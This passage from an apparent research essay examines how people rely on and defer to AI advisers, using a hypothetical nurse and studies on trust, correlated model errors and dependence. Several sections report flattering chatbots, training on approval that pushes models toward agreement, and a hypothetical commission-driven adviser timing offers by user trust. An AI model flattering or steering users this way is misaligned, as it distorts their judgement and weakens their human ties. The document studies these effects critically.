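In these experiments, the remedy that worked was prompt and reliable feedback, which took effect within four conversations. When the outcome of a decision will take years to appear, a user can still get feedback by checking the smaller claims behind the advice. The nurse's chatbot estimates that her savings would last four months. She can check the sum against her bank statements the same evening, and compare a month's actual spending with the estimate before she resigns. She can also ask it about things she knows well, such as the staffing rules on her own ward. People tend not to lower their opinion of an adviser for errors they notice themselves, so it would help her to keep a written tally. But even a chatbot that is good at budgets may misjudge whether she should leave.

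Another approach changes the adviser's behaviour according to how much the user trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, 30 problems each. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They learned the correct answer every time and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

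The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, which reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13 to 31%. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%. Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but the approach also worked with a small real language model. When trust was very low or very high, the share of correct final decisions rose from 58% to 68% among cases where the person and the AI had initially disagreed.

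The same explanations helped less when they were shown on every problem, and showing supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors' decisions worse. A compulsory ten-second pause before the final choice reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message saying that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

This method would be hard to transfer to personal advice. It relied on people reporting their trust after every problem and on immediate feedback, which Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge is missing in most real settings. They also tried to infer trust from the interaction, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust, and none of their methods reliably identified moments of very high or low trust. The method also treats high trust as a warning sign even when the AI deserves it. An adviser with months of conversations might estimate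 trust better, but an adviser on commission could use the same estimate to decide when to make its offer. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against such uses and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

Simpler changes don't require the adviser to know how much the user trusts it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people rely less on an answer that includes "I'm not sure", and that links to sources help them reject wrong answers. Explanations, however, can make people accept both right and wrong recommendations. Prompts to think harder have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people working with an AI on writing tasks were best at judging whether its work contained errors when they were given prompts about its assumptions. Those given "what if" prompts did worse on average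 than those given none.

Providers may have little reason to adopt measures that reduce over-reliance. People tend to give lower ratings to designs that make them deliberate, even when those designs are effective, whereas participants in Cheng and colleagues' study gave higher ratings to the chatbot that took their side. Training an adviser on such ratings is likely to make it agree with users more and prompt them to deliberate less.

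## When deferring to a better-informed adviser is reasonable

Like the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never saw the correct answers, everyone believes a great deal that they cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some of his own such beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor.

Suppose a doctor has good evidence for a diagnosis. Her patient has not seen the evidence and might not understand it, but he has good reason to think she did the necessary tests and can interpret them. Hardwig argues that this makes it rational for him to believe the diagnosis, even though his reason is about the doctor, not the disease. If he insisted on working everything out for himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983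 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig holds that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert judge their merit. He makes an exception for experts who have a stake in the answer, are lying, or are covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

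So epistemic dependence is not a fault in itself, but Hardwig's defence of it covers only some of what the nurse asks her chatbot. She needs reason to think that the chatbot did the work needed to answer her question. When it tells her how resigning would affect her pension, it may have looked up the current rules or produced a plausible answer from similar text, and the answer can look the same either way. She also needs reason to think that the chatbot's provider has no stake in what she decides.

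### Replacing one's own reasons

Some philosophers go further and argue that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended this with an argument about track records, which Lackey (2018) quotes and then criticises in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose the nurse gets 60% of yes-or-no questions about pensions right, an adviser gets 80% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44% of questions. If she always follows the adviser, she will be right 80% of the time. If she sides with herself in half of the disagreements, without knowing which ones she has got right, she will be right only 70% of the time.

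Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's argument to belief in general. On her view, people who accept an authority still have their own reasons but no longer weigh them, much as drivers stop at a red light without considering whether they are in a hurry.

Lackey objects that Zagzebski's view leaves people with no way to notice bad advice. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what he already knows about pills, and Lackey points out that Zagzebski rules out this kind of weighing. Lackey also warns that people who rely entirely on an authority stop collecting their own evidence, and have little to fall back on if they later reject the authority.

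She adds that the track-record argument does not support following an authority every time. It would be better to follow the authority except when its answer is highly doubtful. Whether this works depends on how well the layperson spots errors. Suppose the nurse rejects six of the adviser's 100 answers because they seem absurd to her. Her score rises from 80 to 84 if five of the six are wrong, but falls to 78 if only two are.

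Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, doubts that laypeople are good at spotting expert errors, because true expert judgements often seem absurd to them. For example, in the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host then opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch to the remaining door. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three.

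Grundmann defends a narrower version of replacement, in which the expert's word replaces only those of the layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's field. An expert has usually considered the layperson's evidence already and assessed it better, so a layperson who adds it again is likely to make the judgement worse. A patient can still reject a doctor's advice to take 4,000 pills because he has never heard of any doctor prescribing so many. Grundmann accepts that this safeguard fails in an isolated community with no other source of medical information, where it could be rational to believe the doctor. A user who discusses her life only with a chatbot is moving towards that situation.

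Replacement also applies only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks. The more the chatbot knows about the nurse, the closer it comes to meeting this condition, so personal knowledge can strengthen the case for deferring to it. But she still knows things that its file leaves out, such as how she felt on the ward that morning. Grundmann also excludes questions on which the same evidence allows more than one rational answer, and whether to resign is probably one of them. So even a defender of replacement could tell her to keep weighing her own reasons.

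Lackey says people should treat every expert as jurors treat an expert witness, weighing the testimony alongside the other evidence. People who cannot tell which expert is right can still judge who explains the matter clearly, listens well and takes their concerns seriously. Judging on these grounds may help in choosing a hospital's ethics consultant, but it is a poor way to choose a chatbot, because chatbots can do all of these things well and still give bad advice.

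### What a novice can find out

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman suggests that she can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered. He treats quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly to almost anything, so the nurse learns little from how well hers argues. For supervising AI systems that write software, Lumbroso (2026) proposes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that every important choice should come with the condition under which it would have been different. The nurse could learn more by applying this to her chatbot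 and asking what would have made it advise her to stay. If it mentions a pension bonus due after ten years' service, she can look up whether the bonus exists, in case the chatbot invented it, and how close she is to receiving it.

Credentials show that other experts consider someone competent. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot are test scores and outside evaluations, which apply only to the version tested.

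An adviser's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He warns that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for outsiders to detect. The nurse can find out how her chatbot's provider makes money, but asking a rival chatbot won't help much if its provider makes money in the same way. A union representative or a former colleague may also be biased, but probably in different ways.

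Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Non-experts can easily check some of an expert's claims once enough time has passed. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell whether a repair worked. The nurse will eventually be able to check the chatbot's estimate of how long the savings will last, but cannot check its advice to resign in this way.

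### When two chatbots agree

The remaining kind of evidence, agreement between advisers, is the easiest for a chatbot user to collect, since she can put the same question to a second chatbot in a minute. Suppose the nurse asks whether she would keep a particular pension benefit if she resigned, and at first thinks yes and no are equally likely. Suppose also that each adviser is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. An adviser is then four times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes (0.8) as when it is no (0.2), so one yes gives odds of 4 to 1 that she would keep the benefit.

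If a second, independent adviser also says yes, the odds quadruple again, to 16 to 1. But if the second adviser copies the first, it would have said yes whether the first was right or wrong, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The copier is also right 80% of the time, but its answer adds no evidence. Goldman proves that, in general, a second opinion helps only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong.

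An intermediate case is a second adviser that copies the first adviser's answer half the time and judges independently otherwise. It then agrees with a correct first answer 90% of the time and with a wrong one 60% of the time, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the first answer is correct by 1.5.

| Advisers who say yes | Odds that yes is correct | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 4 to 1 | 80% |
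| Two, the second always copying | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two, the second copying half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Two independent advisers | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Chatbots can make the same mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families tasks such as judging whether one statement follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. In the main test, when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than those of a typical model, which was right only about 68% of the time overall.

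AI models often make the same mistakes, and using better models does not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a different model family to check answers may not help either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), such a checker shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to improve on.

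*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. These probably overstate how alike the models are. Any two forecasters who are unsure whether something will happen will both give it too low a probability if it happens and too high a probability if it doesn't, even if they reasoned separately.

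How a user asks for a second opinion also matters. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that agreement between models on medical questions was informative before they exchanged information, but weak evidence or none afterwards. The nurse should therefore ask the second chatbot her question without telling it what the first one said.

Even then, both chatbots would depend on her account of the quarrels with her manager. If that account is unfair, they may agree because they both relied on it, and a friend who has heard only her side may agree for the same reason. Asking someone who was on the ward could therefore add more than asking a third chatbot.

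### AI systems as authorities

Philosophers have recently asked whether an AI system can be an authority in Raz and Zagzebski's sense. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some can, because authority depends on being in a better position to know, and a system may be in that position without having beliefs. But he denies that a system's output should replace the user's reasons. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. And if the system gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasons is left with none.

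Lange proposes that people should by default defer to a system with a proven advantage, but should withhold or reconsider this deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the system has plausibly not considered.

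He concludes that few current systems qualify for deference, although some narrow tools for reading medical scans come close. A general chatbot's advice to resign fails at least one test, because the chatbot has not been proven reliable in that field. Its explanation of a pension rule might pass if someone had thoroughly tested the chatbot on such questions.

In practice, Lange's position is close to Grundmann's. Under both, people should defer unless there is a specific reason not to, and both depend on the user noticing that reason. A second chatbot that shares the first one's error will not disagree with it, so a lack of disagreement is weak reassurance.

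Lange worries that AI systems show no hesitation or accessible reasoning that might reveal a mistake. Many chatbots now display their reasoning, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that this can lead people to credit them with superior understanding and defer to them more. The paper proposes that a tool has legitimate authority for a task if the user understands well enough what it can and cannot do. By that test, the nurse could reasonably rely on a chatbot to draft her resignation letter, which she can read before sending, but not to decide whether to send it.

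*Caveat Usor* makes a less demanding proposal. It accepts Nguyen's idea of trust as an unquestioning attitude, but adds that users should be ready to start questioning again when they see signs of failure, without having to look for them. This suits people with limited time. It would work for an adviser whose mistakes are easy to notice, but badly for one that flatters, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more.

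### An adviser that predicts satisfaction

Suppose the chatbot has spent months predicting how the nurse will feel about small choices, such as swapping a shift or going to a family party. Its predictions have been right 80% of the time, and hers 60%. The chatbot now predicts that she will be more satisfied in a year if she stays in her job, but she is sure she would be happier if she left.

The nurse might reply that nobody can know her feelings better than she does. Grundmann grants people this authority over their present experience, so a doctor whose tests show no pain cannot overrule a patient who feels it. But she cannot tell by introspection how she will feel next year. That is a factual question, and if the chatbot had a good record on similar questions, that would be a reason to trust its prediction over her own.

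The chatbot's record of success with shifts and parties may not carry over to a career. The chatbot also talks to her every evening, so it can influence how she feels about a choice after she has made it. If it predicts that she will enjoy the party and later dwells on the best moments, it may be helping to make its prediction come true. Predictions she did not see, checked against feelings she reported to someone else, would be better evidence.

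Even a perfect prediction would not settle whether she should stay. She might want to leave because she thinks the ward treats its patients badly, even if she would be less satisfied elsewhere. How much her satisfaction should count against that is a question of value, and the arguments for deference are much weaker for such questions. Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's observation that experts are easiest to identify when there is an undisputed, independent way to check who is right, and that moral questions have no such check. So even if some advisers have better moral judgement, a novice cannot identify them by their track records.

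Deferring to others about values can still be reasonable. Lackey considers someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexism but has a colleague who is good at it. She would do worse if she weighed the colleague's word against her own unreliable impressions than if she simply deferred. Lackey also quotes Paulina Sliwa, who argues that people who suspect their own moral judgement of bias can benefit from letting advice end their deliberation, because more thinking may only produce excuses. In the sexism example, though, the person already cares about avoiding sexism and needs help only in recognising it. The nurse could likewise ask the chatbot whether her plan is fair to her colleagues without asking it how much fairness should matter to her.

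A chatbot with a long memory can also tell its user what she has valued so far. It might point out that she has repeatedly given up better-paid shifts to spend time with her sister. This is useful evidence, but she may decide that she was wrong to give up the shifts or that she now wants something else, and even an accurate prediction of her choice would not give her a reason to make it.

Much personal advice combines facts and values in a single recommendation. The nurse may reasonably accept an adviser's estimate of the chance that the retraining course will suit her. But if the adviser only tells her to buy the course, she cannot accept that estimate without also accepting the adviser's judgement about how much she should be willing to risk.

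## Whether being known makes people dependent

The nurse may be right to accept her chatbot's estimate of how long her savings would last. But if she asks it for such estimates every week, she may eventually become unable to draw up a budget herself, or no longer think to ask her sister. Premise 4 of the worry is that repeated reliance makes a user less able or willing to check the adviser or to stop using it.

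This could happen to her from using any adviser every night, even one that kept no memory of her. To justify the worry about advisers that know their users, we need evidence that this knowledge makes people more dependent. Three recent trials tested this by giving a chatbot personal information about some participants but not others. Other experiments show how chatbots without memory affect people.

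### Practical, emotional and epistemic dependence

The nurse is practically dependent on her chatbot if she could no longer do something without it, such as drawing up a budget or writing to her manager. She is emotionally dependent on it if going without it would leave her distressed or lonely. Someone can have one kind without the other. For example, a bookkeeper who has forgotten long division needs her calculator but may feel no attachment to it. Epistemic dependence is often sensible, as Hardwig argued. It becomes the kind of problem premise 4 describes when the nurse also loses her ways of telling whether she should believe the chatbot, for instance because she no longer asks anyone else.

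Questionnaires about dependence may miss people's reliance on AI for practical tasks. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots, but as a group these 74 did not score as dependent on existing scales, many of which draw on addiction research. Participants described dependence as using chatbots constantly, wanting to save effort, and handing over tasks. They also described losing abilities and feeling inadequate as a result. The typical member of the group that felt dependent strongly agreed that chatbots made life easier, but disagreed with a statement about using them to manage feelings. These self-reports cannot show that any ability declined, but they suggest that a study of emotional attachment alone would miss much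 of what users mean by dependence.

### Five days of relationship advice

The five-day Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues can separate the effects of repetition and personalisation. The researchers randomly assigned 992 participants to a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier conversations, one that had a profile of them based on a questionnaire, or one that kept nothing from one day to the next. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and topics ranged from what participants valued in a relationship to planning a difficult conversation. People in both personalised groups rated their chatbot as much more tailored to them.

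The table shows the main results, with ratings in scale points. The change per session was similar in all three groups except where noted.

| Outcome | Change per session | Memory compared with no personalisation | Questionnaire compared with no personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Perceived competence | +0.14 | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
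| Stated readiness to take its advice | +0.08 | 0.34 lower at the first session | 0.39 lower at the first session, then rose faster |
| Personal disclosures counted in messages | +0.16 | Rose faster, by a further 0.10 per session | No clear difference |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Measured once | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Measured once | 0.48 more | No detectable difference |
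| Comfort asking experts for advice | Measured before and after | No detectable difference | 0.30 higher |

Most of the changes came with repeated sessions. People grew closer to the chatbot at about the same rate whether it remembered them or started afresh every day. Averaged over the study, closeness was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. The analysis excludes the roughly one in ten participants who did not finish all five sessions. If they liked the chatbot less, the rise in the table is somewhat too large, but the groups lost people at similar rates, so this should not have hidden an effect of personalisation.

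To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked participants after the last conversation to list alternative uses for a paperclip, and promised a bonus for plausible ones. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, ten of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. Participants who had talked to the chatbot with memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did, but they accepted about half a suggestion more from the plausible ten. If that difference is real, it is an improvement, because the bonus rewarded accepting good suggestions. However, it comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Some of the "impossible" uses are also debatable. For example, a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle. The results may also not apply to personal advice,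 such as how to handle a quarrel, which people may judge less carefully than uses for a paperclip.

The result on disclosure is also exploratory, but it matters more for a long relationship. All three groups reported that their conversations became deeper and more intimate, to about the same extent. The researchers also had a language model count the opinions, experiences, feelings and facts that people revealed about themselves. This count grew faster in the memory group, where it averaged 3.3 over the study, against 3.0 without personalisation, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. So people may tell a chatbot more when it remembers them, without noticing. The chatbot then adds what they say to its file on them, which could encourage them to tell it still more. Five days are too few to show whether this continues or stops once people have said most of what they want to say.

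### A difference that appeared before any memory existed

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than those in the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too early may feel intrusive. This might explain the result for the questionnaire group, whose chatbot had a profile of each person from the start, but it is hard to see how it could explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on.

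However, the chatbots also had different instructions. Both personalised versions had a page of guidance on how to tailor answers, which the plain version lacked, and the researchers note that this may explain the gap at the first session. The gap was about the same size in both personalised groups, so the guidance could account for nearly all of it, and the portraits for very little. The same problem affects every later comparison with the plain chatbot, because the chatbots still differed in both their instructions and their information about users. A fourth group, with the tailoring guidance but no information about users, would have separated the effect of the guidance from that of the information.

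### Comfort with human advisers

Before and after the study, participants rated how comfortable they were asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice. By the end they were more comfortable asking the chatbot than any of the people. Those who had used the plain chatbot or the one with memory had also become less comfortable asking people. This is the finding most favourable to premise 4, because the nurse checks her chatbot mainly by asking other people.

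But knowledge of the user does not seem to be the cause. Memory made no detectable difference to people's comfort with human advisers, and in the questionnaire group, whose chatbot knew the most about them at the start, comfort with friends and experts did not fall. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a large bank of answers clearly feels like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. People in both personalised groups were also slightly less inclined than the others to say it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so some of the fall in comfort might have come from spending a week thinking about hurt feelings and difficult conversations.

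### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that varied a chatbot's memory separately from its manner. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made it more or less "relationship-seeking" with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user, while the least was formal and cold. The researchers also randomly assigned whether the chatbot could use earlier conversations, and whether people discussed personal matters or British politics.

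On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot scored about 10 points higher on feeling understood than people who talked to relationship-avoiding ones. They also scored 6 points higher both on sadness when conversations ended and on intention to seek AI companionship in future. Their reliance, which covered acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, was 3 points higher. The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and in the fourth week they scored 10 points higher.

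Memory had much less effect. It did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, and it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, and made AI seem more conscious, by 4.5 points. Participants noticed the memory, rating the chatbot's memory of them at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not.

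Kirk and colleagues also found that people can feel known by a chatbot that has no record of them. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, relationship-seeking versions scored 13 points higher for perceived personalisation than relationship-avoiding ones. If the nurse feels that her chatbot knows her, some of that feeling may come from its tone, and deleting her file would not remove that part.

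The strongest sign of emotional dependence in the trial was that people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking versions began 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. The researchers compared the trends for each person and found that 23% showed this pattern of wanting more and liking less. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal.

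This pattern still falls short of what most people would call dependence. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sorry that something is ending without being unable to stop. When given the option, about 44% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, roughly twice the rate among people in a parallel trial who had talked to it only once, though the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. But the month of conversation with a relationship-seeking chatbot brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health that would justify the attachment.

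### Following advice and being better off

The clearest evidence that being known increases reliance comes from Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice from GPT-4o. For half of the people receiving advice, the researchers gave the model their demographic details, their questionnaire answers and what they had written about their problem. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of these people said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose chatbot started without this information. The effect is small, with a credible interval from almost zero to 8 percentage points. Telling the model to be more careful or to give more actionable advice made no reliable difference.

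These percentages probably overstate how much people defer to a chatbot, because 59.5% of a control group that talked about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Talking about a personal problem instead of a hobby raised the figure by about 16 points, and personal information raised it by about four.

A rise in reliance is welcome if the advice is good. A filter in this trial caught harmful replies before anyone saw them, and without it fewer than 1% of participants would have received one. So the trial shows that personal information makes people somewhat more likely to follow mostly safe advice, but not whether it would make them follow bad advice. People with the personalised version also reported higher well-being at the follow-up than those with the other version, which fits the providers' claim that knowing a person makes advice more useful.

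In this trial, talking about a problem lowered well-being for a while, and by the follow-up, people who had received advice were doing no better than those who had chatted about hobbies. The advice may still have been useful, since someone can make a better decision about a job without feeling happier three weeks later. But high rates of following advice don't prove that people benefit from it. The trial could also show only reliance, not dependence, because each participant had just one conversation.

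### Feeling understood by a chatbot with no memory

If an AI adviser makes other people seem less worth talking to, its user loses both company and second opinions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether flattery has this effect. In its longest study, 1,364 Americans were divided into four groups for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on their group. The fourth group used no chatbot. The conversations covered topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

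People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. Participants who used the flattering version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This suggests that the chatbot had raised the standard by which they judged other people.

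But they spent no less time with others and felt no less understood by them, so the harm so far was to how satisfying they found company. A separate study of 592 people hints at how flattery might affect whether people seek second opinions. After one conversation with the flattering chatbot, people expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough. The nurse might not call her sister for that reason. These effects were small, and the researchers measured what people expected of the next conversation, not whether it took place.

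All of this happened without the chatbot knowing its users. The researchers reset its history after every conversation, and people still felt better understood by it as the weeks went on. Ibrahim and colleagues expect memory to add to the effect, because a chatbot that already knows the background can offer understanding without the user having to explain herself. That is plausible, but the memory results from the five-day and four-week trials give it little support so far. Removing the chatbot's flattery would probably help the nurse's other relationships more than removing its memory.

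### Working without the adviser

Researchers can test whether people have become practically dependent on help by taking it away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did this in three experiments. In each, some participants solved a series of problems with GPT-5 available, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

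| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved after working alone | Skipped after using AI | Skipped after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. It excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment instead used a pretest taken without the AI. The difference in solving shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The reading experiment, which also had a pretest, found clear differences in both.

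In the second experiment, people's results seemed to depend on how they had used the AI. The 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have solved fewer problems because they were less interested in the task.

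Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow by comparison, and that people who never struggle do not find out what they can do. A simpler explanation could be practice, since people who worked alone had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while many of the others had practised very little. People could also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool. The researchers tested participants immediately, so the effect might have vanished by the next day.

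The AI in these experiments had no information about the people it helped. Such information might make the loss of practice worse. Without it, a chatbot can draw up the nurse's budget only after she collects her bills and decides which of them matter. A chatbot with access to her accounts could produce the budget without her doing either, and she would lose that practice too. Providers offer this extra convenience, and none of these experiments measured what people lose through it.

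People might also come to depend on an adviser designed to reduce dependence by giving hints or asking users what they think before it answers. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that someone who reflects only when software prompts her may lose the habit of doing so unprompted. People may also learn to click through the prompts, as they do with repeated warnings. Researchers have mostly tested such prompts within single sessions, which are too short to measure whether independent judgement survives months of use.

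### When a lost skill matters

Even a permanent loss of skill may be harmless. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They argue that a person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. On this view, losing a skill disempowers her only if she needed it to see her situation accurately, to judge what matters to her, or to act on that judgement. Deferring to someone else need not disempower her either.

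By this standard, the nurse could safely forget how to lay out a CV. It would be much worse to lose the ability to tell whether she is unhappy with nursing or only with her current ward, because she needs that ability to judge the chatbot's advice and to know what to ask for. The fractions experiments tested a skill closer to laying out a CV. One could object that GPS sometimes fails, and that a sailor who can't navigate without it is then in danger. Sharma and colleagues' definition is about outcomes for a person, so it does not count a loss of ability as disempowering while the substitute works. Premise 4 is about the ability to check and to leave, so for the nurse the loss matters earlier than under their definition.

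Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or with a research group called ACS, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. An automated system rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle or health than in those about technical subjects.

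Some of the conversations show extreme practical dependence on an adviser. Users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. They appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. A few later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The low rate is reassuring about single conversations but is weaker evidence about dependence. The system rated each transcript separately, so its ratings could not reflect whether the nurse had asked for one script this year or 200. It rated the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because transcripts rarely show what a person did afterward. One in 1,000 would still be a large number of conversations for a service with many millions of users.

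In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users gave these ratings at the time of the conversation, before they could have known how the advice would turn out. People who leave ratings may be unusual, and some may have good reasons for wanting someone else to decide. But if approval is highest where users hand over the most judgement, a provider that trains its model on approval may unintentionally increase dependence.

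### Leaving a long record behind

Dorri and Zwick predicted that a user would find it hard to replace an adviser that holds years of her history. The trials could hardly test this, because participants had little history to lose after five days or four weeks, and the researchers did not offer them a rival chatbot that lacked that history.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users over a longer period. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using it. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but those who had told their characters more about themselves were not. If a record of personal disclosures tied people to a chatbot, one would expect those who had disclosed more to be more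 likely to stay. The comparison is rough, because the researchers measured what users had disclosed, and a character may have remembered little of it.

The same study found that people who were more involved with their companions at the follow-up spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that companions displace human contact. But they measured all three in the same survey, so people who were already lonely may instead have turned to chatbots for company. The three-week experiment with flattering chatbots, which could separate cause from effect, found no fall in time spent with others, though it may have been too short to produce one.

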